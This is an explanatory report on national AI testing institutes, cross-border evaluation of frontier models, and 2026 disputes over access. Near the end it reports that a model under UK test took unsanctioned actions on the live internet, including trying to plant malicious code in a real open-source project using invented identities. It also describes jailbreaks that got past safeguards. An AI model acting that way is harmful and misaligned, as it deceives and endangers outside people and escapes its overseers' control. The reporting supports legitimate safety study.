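# Cross-border review and mutual recognition among national AI institutes

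## National AI institutes and the difference between testing and approving

National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence models, mainly for abilities that could cause grave harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Britain founded one in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of these institutes (the Network). Most of the models that concern them come from a few companies in the United States and China, so institutes in other countries work largely on foreign models.

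Cross-border review means that one state's institute examines a model built by a developer from another state. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each state gives the other's tests, certificates or approvals legal effect at home. States have such agreements for medicines and aircraft. No government has announced one for frontier AI, and the institutes do not currently approve anything that another state could recognize.

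### What a safety protocol contains

A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near the highest level of capability. Several have written safety protocols, which are rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their own models. A typical protocol sets thresholds of dangerous capability, tests for whether a model has reached one, safeguards the company must then put in place, and conditions for releasing the model or continuing to build it. Companies use different terms for these parts. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some domains.

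OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It is concerned with harms on the scale of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then secure the model to a set standard and have working safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do,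 the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

All of those decision-makers are inside OpenAI. For example, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened security, paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and continued the rest. It also committed to working with government agencies on testing. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model. By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself, as Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) had reported in August. Outside testers could add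 evidence, but OpenAI decided what the evidence meant under its rules and whether to keep those rules.

Protocols also change quickly. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the version history from Anthropic (2026) shows four versions taking effect between late February and late May 2026. A fifth, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), followed on July 8. Some changes affected only wording, but others were substantive. The May version moved the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and the one before it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing the company, request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic has also checked its own compliance, disclosing in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for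 drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. That may well be right, but no public authority was responsible for reviewing the judgment.

### The institutes and their powers

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on February 14, 2025. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) records the new emphasis on national security and crime. An OECD catalogue entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes the institute's work as research, model evaluation and international coordination, and does not mention licensing models or approving protocols.

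Its American counterpart has had three names. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called recent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which probably explains the new wording. The center's earlier work was published under the name CAISI, which is still more familiar.

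The center works with developers by voluntary agreement. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists these agreements, unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, and assessments of adversaries' systems, but no power to license a model or block a release. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow pre-deployment evaluation, meaning tests before public release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what the model itself can do. A bad result leads to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

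The center's mandate also includes representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This matters for cooperation because the institute with the best access to American models is also instructed to resist some of the rules that other states might want to apply to those models.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, opened a second American channel, this one run by national security agencies. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified standard for cyber capabilities and also decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The director's decision is closer to an official ruling than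 anything CAISI does, but it establishes only that a model is powerful enough to deserve a closer look, not that the model or the developer's protocol is adequate. The Federation's article objects that one official both writes and applies the standard, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The voluntary testing framework that the White House finished in August was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and foreign governments can hardly judge a result against a standard they have not seen.

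The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator as well as an evaluator. It enforces the AI Act against companies, including foreign ones, that offer general-purpose models in the EU.

Four smaller institutes matter for what follows.

- Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and Japan remained a member of the Network in 2026.
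- South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications; the Network met in Seoul in 2026.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute, based at a university research center, published guidance in 2026 on testing whole AI systems as opposed to bare models.
- Canada's institute, founded in November 2024 and confusingly also abbreviated CAISI, published a paper in 2026 on how much evaluators should disclose.

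UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Singaporean and Canadian papers. Both papers are about how to test, not about permission to release a model.

### From a test result to an approval

An approval is a decision with legal effect that a protocol or a model meets a requirement. DualChem illustrates how this differs from a test. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, built by the company Scale AI with the American center. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions and, as FedScoop reported, found that models answered about half correctly and the best about 67 percent. Even when a model recognized a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. These findings are useful for assessing risk, but they don't establish whether 67 percent is too high for public release, or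 whether a developer with good monitoring should get more leeway than one without. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government has to make those decisions.

A government could write detailed technical rules itself, or it could approve rules that a company has written for itself. In the second case, the developer drafts a protocol and submits it to a regulator, which accepts it or sends it back. Once accepted, the protocol is legally binding, and the developer needs fresh consent to change an important threshold. This approach is attractive because developers know their own systems best and can revise a protocol faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The developers' greater knowledge is also a weakness, because a regulator that gets most of its information from the company may officially approve lenient rules.

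To apply OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, a regulator would have to ask how much help to a novice counts as "meaningful", whether OpenAI's tests would detect that much help, whether the safeguards would hold against determined users, and who checks that the company did what it promised. An institute's evaluation helps answer the second question and part of the third. The first is a judgment about acceptable risk, and checking that the company kept its promises requires inspection powers that a voluntary testing agreement may not provide.

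Some laws apply to the protocols but do not provide for this kind of approval. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A company's account of its own compliance can help a regulator, but it does not have the effect of a regulator's decision.

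### The steps of cross-border cooperation

The home state is where a developer is established and controls the model from. A host state is one where people use the model but whose government does not control the developer. When people in Canada use an American model, the United States is the home state and Canada is the host state. The table lists the possible steps in cooperation between states, ordered from those in which the host state gives up the least to those in which it gives up the most.

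| Step | What the states do | Who decides for the host state | Legal effect of the foreign work in the host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Exchange methods, warnings or results | The host state | None |
| Joint testing | Coordinate tests of one model, or share results from separate tests | The host state | None; the report is evidence |
| Reliance | The host uses foreign findings in place of some tests of its own | The host state, case by case | None by itself; only the host's own decision has effect |
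| One-sided recognition | The host provides in its own law that certain foreign tests or approvals count | The foreign authority, on the matters covered | The foreign result counts until the host changes its law |
| Mutual recognition | Two or more states agree to accept each other's results | Whichever authority did the review, on the matters covered | The result counts in every participating state, on the agreed terms |
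| Single international approval | States give the decision to a common body | The common body | One decision has effect in all member states |

Only the first two steps have a clear public record for frontier models. The Network shares methods, and in 2026 it finished its first guidance document on good evaluation practice. Britain and the United States tested models jointly in 2024. In July 2026 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covers a model from a third country, China. No published decision shows an authority formally relying on a foreign institute's test, though officials may well rely on one another's findings in private.

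The largest jump in the table is between reliance and recognition. Under reliance, Canadian officials could read an American report, find the tests too easy and run their own. Under recognition, they would have accepted the American result in advance and could refuse it only on grounds that their law or the agreement allowed. An agreement limited to test reports might stop Canada from demanding a second round of tests but still let it decide that the measured risk was too high. An agreement that covered approvals would take away that decision too. Before agreeing to recognition, states usually want a finding of equivalence, meaning that the other side's rules, though different, achieve the same level of protection.

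An institute also has to issue approvals before another country can recognize them. The American institute does not approve safety protocols, so a British law accepting its approvals would have no effect.

### Why states would want to share the work

Frontier AI developers are based in only a few countries, but their models could cause harm in almost any country. A cyberattack planned with an American or Chinese model might hit a hospital in Kenya, a member of the Network with no frontier developer. Kenya's government has good reason to want assurance about such models, but it has much less leverage over the companies than the American or Chinese government does.

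If every host state responded with a full review, the burden would grow quickly. Had ten authorities each needed to approve every version of Anthropic's protocol, the five versions of 2026 would have required fifty reviews in under five months, for one company. Evaluators are also scarce. In its 2026 paper for the Network on what evaluators should prioritize when time, computing power and access are limited, France's institute advised them to start by establishing which decision a test will inform. Each additional institute that receives a model without its safeguards is also one more place from which the model could be stolen or misused.

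Some repeated testing is worthwhile. A second institute may find a dangerous capability that the first one missed, test in a language that the first one ignored, or be less inclined to protect the developer. The last reason matters most for American models, because a host state that gave up its own tests would depend on a US institute whose mandate includes defending American technology against foreign regulation.

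## How the joint US–UK tests of 2024 worked and what they found

The joint tests grew out of a memorandum of understanding that the British and American governments signed on April 1, 2024, five months after each had announced an AI safety institute. According to the UK government's public summary of the terms, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do research together and explore exchanging staff. They would also share information within the limits of national law and contracts. An institute may, for example, have promised a developer to keep something confidential even from a friendly government. The summary does not require either side to accept the other's results. The two governments also committed to developing similar partnerships with other countries,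 according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. UK AISI announced arrangements with Australia and Germany in 2026.

The arrangement was in use by June 2024. UK AISI tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, then shared the results with the American institute under the memorandum. This went beyond the one test the memorandum had specified, which was of a publicly accessible model. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* mentions the test but does not include UK AISI's findings. The commentator Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suspected that UK AISI had only shallow access, partly because Anthropic described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. This is a guess based on what Anthropic left out. If he was right, a reassuring result would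 have meant little, because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it.

The American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), secured its own access that summer. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024, covering major new models before and after their release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding. From the start, US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI in giving the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Both companies were domestic for US AISI and foreign for UK AISI, so each of the evaluations that followed paired the developer's home state with a host state.

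### From early access to a published report

The first joint evaluation covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024 under the same name as the June model. The second covered o1, which OpenAI released on December 5. Much stronger models have long since replaced both, so the scores now matter mainly as a record of how the two institutes worked together.

In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI described a procedure with four steps, all within a limited period of access before release:

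1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a development set, which is a set of practice tasks.
2. They read through the results, looking for faults that could have made the model seem weaker than it was, and adjusted the prompts and the test environment.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results and wrote the report.

In the o1 tests, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) still found problems after the first full run, so they went back to the practice tasks, fixed what they could and ran everything again.

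The repairs were necessary because many of the tests ran the model as an agent, using software tools over a series of steps. The testing software sent the model a task and a list of tools, read the command the model wrote in reply, ran it in an isolated virtual computer and returned the output. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. If the software could not read a command, the model could fail a task it was capable of doing. In the Claude tests, for example, the model sometimes found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. UK AISI's staff identified these cases by hand and counted them as correct. That seems fair, but it makes a score depend partly on how carefully the evaluators check for such cases, and institutes in two countries may not check with the same care.

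Both developers received the initial findings before releasing their models. The institutes published their Claude results on November 19, four weeks after the model came out, and their o1 results on December 18, about two weeks after o1's release. A third government that relied on the public reports would have received them only when the models were already in use.

### What "joint" meant

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes each ran their own tests and worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They used the same basic agent design, and US AISI ran some of its benchmarks in Inspect, a software toolkit from UK AISI. In most domains, however, they gave the models different tasks. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) accurately described the testing as parallel and put "joint" in quotation marks.

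**Biology.** US AISI gave both models 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research skills with scores from PhD-level experts. Of these, 600 were on DNA and protein sequences, 244 on tables in research papers, 181 on figures, 108 on laboratory protocols and 33 on molecular cloning. With software tools for the sequence and cloning questions, Claude did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on tables and worse on the rest. o1 matched the experts only on tables. When US AISI instead took o1's most frequent answer over 20 tries, it also reached expert level on cloning. US AISI then made 200 of the sequence questions open-ended, and o1 and most of the other models generally did worse, which suggests that the answer choices had helped them.

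UK AISI did not publish its biology findings on either model. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives no reason, though details about biological capabilities may well be too sensitive to publish. The only public results on biology therefore came from the developers' home country. A Canadian official, for example, could not learn from the reports whether a second government had seen anything worrying.

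US AISI tested cybersecurity skills with Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In each task, the model must solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. Every model got ten attempts at each task, with up to 100 messages per attempt. US AISI's main score counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the o1 evaluation, according to US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

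UK AISI used 47 similar tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 that it had developed privately. A model is less likely to have seen private tasks in its training data, but outsiders can't check them. Expert reviewers rated each task by the level of skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. Few tasks were above apprentice level, and none required the skills of a national hacking agency. UK AISI's staff also gave Claude hints or other help on three tasks it had failed on its own, but it still could not complete them.

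**Software and AI development.** US AISI used nine of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine learning model's quality or speed. A score of 0% means the agent made no improvement, and 100% means it matched the best human result. UK AISI used 14 families of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. Some take a human expert a few minutes and others many hours.

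Both institutes found that users could often get around the safeguards in the version of Claude they tested, as earlier research had found with other models. They did not test o1's safeguards.

The table gives the main scores outside biology and safeguards. Each cell gives the new model's score first, then the best score among the reference models, which are publicly available models that the institute ran through the same tests. The cybersecurity rows count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, while the other rows average performance across attempts.

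| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) / best reference | o1 / best reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | US AISI | 32.5% / 35% | 45% / 35% |
| Cyber tasks, technical non-expert level | UK AISI | 90% / 82% | 79% / 90% |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice level | UK AISI | 36% / 29% | 46% or 36% / 46% |
| MLAgentBench | US AISI | 57% / 48% | 48% / 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% / 64% | 50% / 67% |
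| Machine learning | UK AISI | 5% / 0% | 2% / 2% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% / 35% | 57% / 58% |

Most of the gaps are small, and some depend on the scoring rule. On MLAgentBench, o1 trailed the best reference model by a point on average, but when US AISI counted only the best of ten attempts, o1 led by 81% to 78%. The reports also contain a few inconsistencies. For instance, the summary of the Claude evaluation lists the best reference model's MLAgentBench score as 48%, while the detailed results list it as 46%. These inconsistencies don't change the overall finding that both models were roughly level with the best models already available, but a regulator that attached legal consequences to a particular score would need to know which figure was right.

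### What a third country could learn from the o1 cyber tests

If Canadian officials had read the o1 report in December 2024 to find out whether the model was unusually good at hacking, the American and British results would have seemed to conflict. On the American tests, o1 scored 45% and the best reference model 35%. On the British tests at the non-expert level, o1 scored 79% and the best reference model 90%.

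The first thing to check is how precise the scores are. With 40 tasks, each either solved or not, the standard error of a 45% score is roughly

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.079,

or about 8 percentage points. US AISI reported the same figure, and 7.6 points for the best reference model. This means that with a different sample of 40 tasks of the same kind, o1's score could easily have been 8 points higher or lower. If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference between them would have been about 11 points, which is more than the 10-point gap.

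That calculation is too pessimistic because the models took the same test. o1 solved all 14 tasks that the best reference model solved, plus four more. Comparing the models task by task reduces the standard error of the difference to about 5 points, so o1's lead is about twice the standard error. This is some evidence that o1 was better at tasks like these, but it rests on only four tasks. If two equally able models differed on four tasks, there would be a one in eight chance that the same model would solve all four. Three of the four were cryptography problems that no reference model solved. o1 solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one, and the scoring rule counted each the same.

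The gap in the British results is just as uncertain. UK AISI used 29 tasks at the non-expert level in its Claude evaluation. If it used the same number for o1, the scores of 79% and 90% correspond to 23 and 26 tasks, a difference of three. UK AISI judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best reference models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The apprentice-level result is less clear because the published figures conflict. The cyber summary in the technical report gives 46% for both o1 and the best reference model, but the detailed results in the same report and US AISI's web summary give o1 36%. The report lists 13 tasks at this level. Solving six of them would give 46% and solving five would give 38%, so the 36% figure may have come from a different set of tasks. Either o1 tied with the best reference model or it did slightly worse. With so few tasks, the standard error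 is about 14 points, which is larger than the possible 10-point gap.

The Canadian officials could therefore have concluded that o1 solved many beginner-level security tasks and some harder ones, was broadly comparable to models already on the market, and might have an edge in cryptography. The successes are solid evidence because the model completed those tasks, but the failures are weaker evidence. The institutes had limited time, UK AISI tried only one kind of agent for the cyber tasks, and both institutes spent much less than it would have cost to pay people to do the same work. A determined user with more time might have got more out of the model, and UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities.

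The results neither confirm nor contradict each other, because the two institutes used different tasks. A score of 45% on one set cannot be compared with 79% on another, and a British test could check an American one only if the two had at least some tasks in common. The results also do not show how much o1 would help a real attacker, since competition puzzles are only a rough stand-in for breaking into a hospital or a bank. US AISI and UK AISI warned that their error estimates did not include the effect of using a different agent design.

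That effect may be large. The December evaluation included the upgraded Claude as a reference model, so the institutes tested the same model again a month later, although the October version was a pre-release one and may have differed slightly. On MLAgentBench, Claude's score fell from 57% to 49%. The December average covers only eight of the nine tasks, but Claude had scored 58% on those eight in the first evaluation, so the missing task doesn't explain the drop. Between the two evaluations, US AISI had raised the attempts per task from five to ten and changed the limits on messages and running time. On UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, Claude's score rose from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13, probably because it solved one more task in a set with one fewer.

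Chance may account for part of these changes. But if a government had set a limit of 50% on MLAgentBench, Claude would have been above it in the first evaluation and below it in the second, even though the same institute ran both. Comparing results from two institutes with different tests is even harder. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to UK AISI but repeatedly objected to the lack of standardization between the British and American institutes.

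### Why neither report could serve as an approval

Both technical reports open with a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign that any system is "safe or appropriate for release". US AISI and UK AISI called the findings preliminary and partial, and said judging the size and likelihood of the risks would require information they had not examined.

The disclaimer fits what the institutes did. As with the DualChem chemistry questions, they measured performance without setting a pass mark. Comparing a new model with those already on sale does not provide one, because if those models are too risky, a new model that matches them is too.

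The safeguard tests had a similar limit. US AISI and UK AISI measured how well Claude's built-in defenses worked, but did not determine which requests it ought to refuse. They noted that developers define acceptable use differently and that some of the relevant factors differ between countries, including between the United States and Britain. A government that wanted to approve the safeguards would have to decide under its own laws what Claude should refuse.

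The institutes also tested a version of o1 that lacked some of the safety measures OpenAI planned for the public release. This version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which the evaluators could only partly work around. The missing safeguards may have made it more likely than the public version to help with dangerous tasks, while the tool-calling faults may have made it look less capable. On a group of tasks called Bugged Tools, which require an agent to cope with unreliable software, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview, an earlier version that OpenAI had released in September. The tool-calling faults may partly explain the gap. US AISI and UK AISI made no claims about any other version of o1, so an approval based on their report would not have covered the public version.

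The upgraded Claude could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and clicking, a new feature that Anthropic presented as groundbreaking. The joint report does not describe any test of this feature. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the company's own safety teams evaluated it, with some outside testing, and found no signs of catastrophic risk.

The developers made the release decisions. Anthropic mentioned the joint test in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), then gave its own conclusion that the model could stay at AI Safety Level 2, a category in its Responsible Scaling Policy, without saying whether the institutes' findings had affected that conclusion. OpenAI noted in its system card for o1, which describes the model's safety testing, that the two institutes had evaluated the model, but did not include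 the results.

To treat the o1 report as an approval, a country would have needed to decide how much hacking ability was too much, test the public version's safeguards, find out what UK AISI had learned about biology, and check whether OpenAI had changed the model since the tests.

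## How institutes gain and lose access to foreign models

A third government that wanted those answers would have needed OpenAI's help, just as UK AISI had needed it to test o1. Leading developers voluntarily let UK AISI test their models before release, as Stan explained in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The arrangement also depends on the American government, which can stop it and intervened twice in 2026.

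How much permission an institute needs depends on how the developer has released the model. Once a company sells access, an institute can test the model as a customer, but only with the customer safeguards in place. The institute needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release or with its safeguards off. Open-weight models are easier to study because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Neither the developer nor its government can take the weights back. British and American testers can therefore examine many Chinese models without asking anyone in China, though only after release.

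Companies that cooperate can give institutes extensive access. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, unreleased configurations and internal security information. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that their findings contributed to changes in the company's defenses. An institute that gets a model only after launch can still find weaknesses, but users already have the model by then.

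### What the institutes tested in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI's publication list shows no joint evaluation of an American model after the o1 report of December 2024. Its next joint evaluation with the American institute came in July 2026 and covered a Chinese model. The table lists the main tests that either institute published in 2025 and 2026.

| Published | Models | Developer's home state | Institute | Subject |
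|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Opus 4.5 | United States | UK AISI | Misaligned behavior |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | CAISI | Cyber, software, science, mathematics |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | United States | UK AISI | Cyber |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | United States | UK AISI | Cyber |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | UK AISI | Cyber |
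| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | Both | Cyber |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | UK AISI | Cyber |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | United States | UK AISI | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |

CAISI also tested American models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Other countries have often been able to read more about those models from the foreign institute than from CAISI.

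The joint test of Kimi K3 worked differently from the 2024 tests. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. NIST posted the assessment on July 23, so the institutes began testing before they could run the model on their own machines. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could use.

They relied mainly on two tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, in stages that end with the ability to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest models reached it on an average of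 20 tasks.

The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the most cyber-capable American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this shows only that Kimi K3 can break into small, weakly defended systems.

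UK AISI and CAISI published one set of scores under both names. A third country therefore does not have to reconcile two sets of tasks and scores, as it would with the o1 report, but it also cannot tell whether two teams reached the same result independently. A Chinese model was a politically easy choice for a joint test because neither government had a domestic company to protect, and China could not have stopped the testing once the weights were public.

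### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provided for a formal procedure to give the US government early access to American models, with a classified cyber assessment and a 30-day access period. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design the process. A developer starts the process by asking the government to assess a model still in development. A model that meets the classified standard becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer and the government then jointly choose which trusted partners will have early access, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening critical infrastructure.

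Developers can decline to take part. Under the order, these provisions also cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the access period was reportedly 90 days before lobbying cut it to 30. The Congressional Research Service saw possible gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria cover too few models, or the period is too short to find the risks.

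The order does not define a covered frontier model. In August, the government finalized a framework that might define the term, but it had still not published the framework in September. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) notes that the government also did not disclose the testing metrics or a start date when it finalized the framework.

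The order does not mention foreign institutes. UK AISI might count as a trusted partner, and would then get a covered model only after the government's 30-day period, or it might fall outside the process. The Federation of American Scientists objects that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners and wants NIST to publish some. With published criteria, an allied institute could at least find out whether it qualified.

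### The export directive of June 2026

The administration signed an order that ruled out using its own terms to require licenses. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which the order had not ruled out, to impose a license requirement on one company.

The requirement applied to Anthropic's newest model, which came in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners.

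UK AISI had already tested Fable's defenses. On June 9, Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote that in only a few hours his colleagues had developed a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that produced harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for attacks with several steps. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggested that this finding may have prompted the American action, but also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that a jailbreak Amazon found had alarmed the Commerce Department. An official told Axios that another company had raised the alarm, which fits better with the Amazon explanation.

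On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it gave any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reported that officials had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. They wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which they thought might take a few weeks.

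Anthropic disputed the grounds because it believed that the jailbreak worked in only one case and that the same method would draw similar abilities from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the company as accepting that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The letter gave no details of the security concern, so a foreign government could not judge who was right.

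Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not one. A customer with employees in Canada challenged the directive in court. If this legal theory stands, the US government could require a license whenever a foreign institute tests an American model over the internet, even if the model never leaves the company's servers.

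The government withdrew the restrictions in stages. On June 26, it exempted certain trusted partners, all American, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without a directive. On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include international partners.

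Foreign institutes almost certainly lost access for part of June. The license requirement covered every foreign person, Axios listed foreign governments among those blocked, and Chatham House wrote that the restrictions extended to safety institutes outside the United States. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos early in June, but the EU lost it within days. The Commerce Department could have given UK AISI a license privately, but no published source mentions one. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July 25, so any interruption lasted six weeks at most. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing the model until September.

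The July tests gave Anthropic reasons of its own for caution. UK AISI ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges over four days. The AI agents had access to the open internet and, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, some safety filters were off. In ten attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. A person rejected the code, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

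Anthropic blamed failures in both security controls and the model's behavior. It paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment. It also raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model would cause catastrophic harm, from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model cites recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as the reason. The incident UK AISI reported was probably one of them. If so, a foreign institute's test, which also showed how such testing can go wrong, changed the developer's own view of the risk.

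### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released that next model on September 1, again in two forms. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 went only to American organizations. The *Financial Times* reported that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this a first for the company. METR, an American research group, did test the new model.

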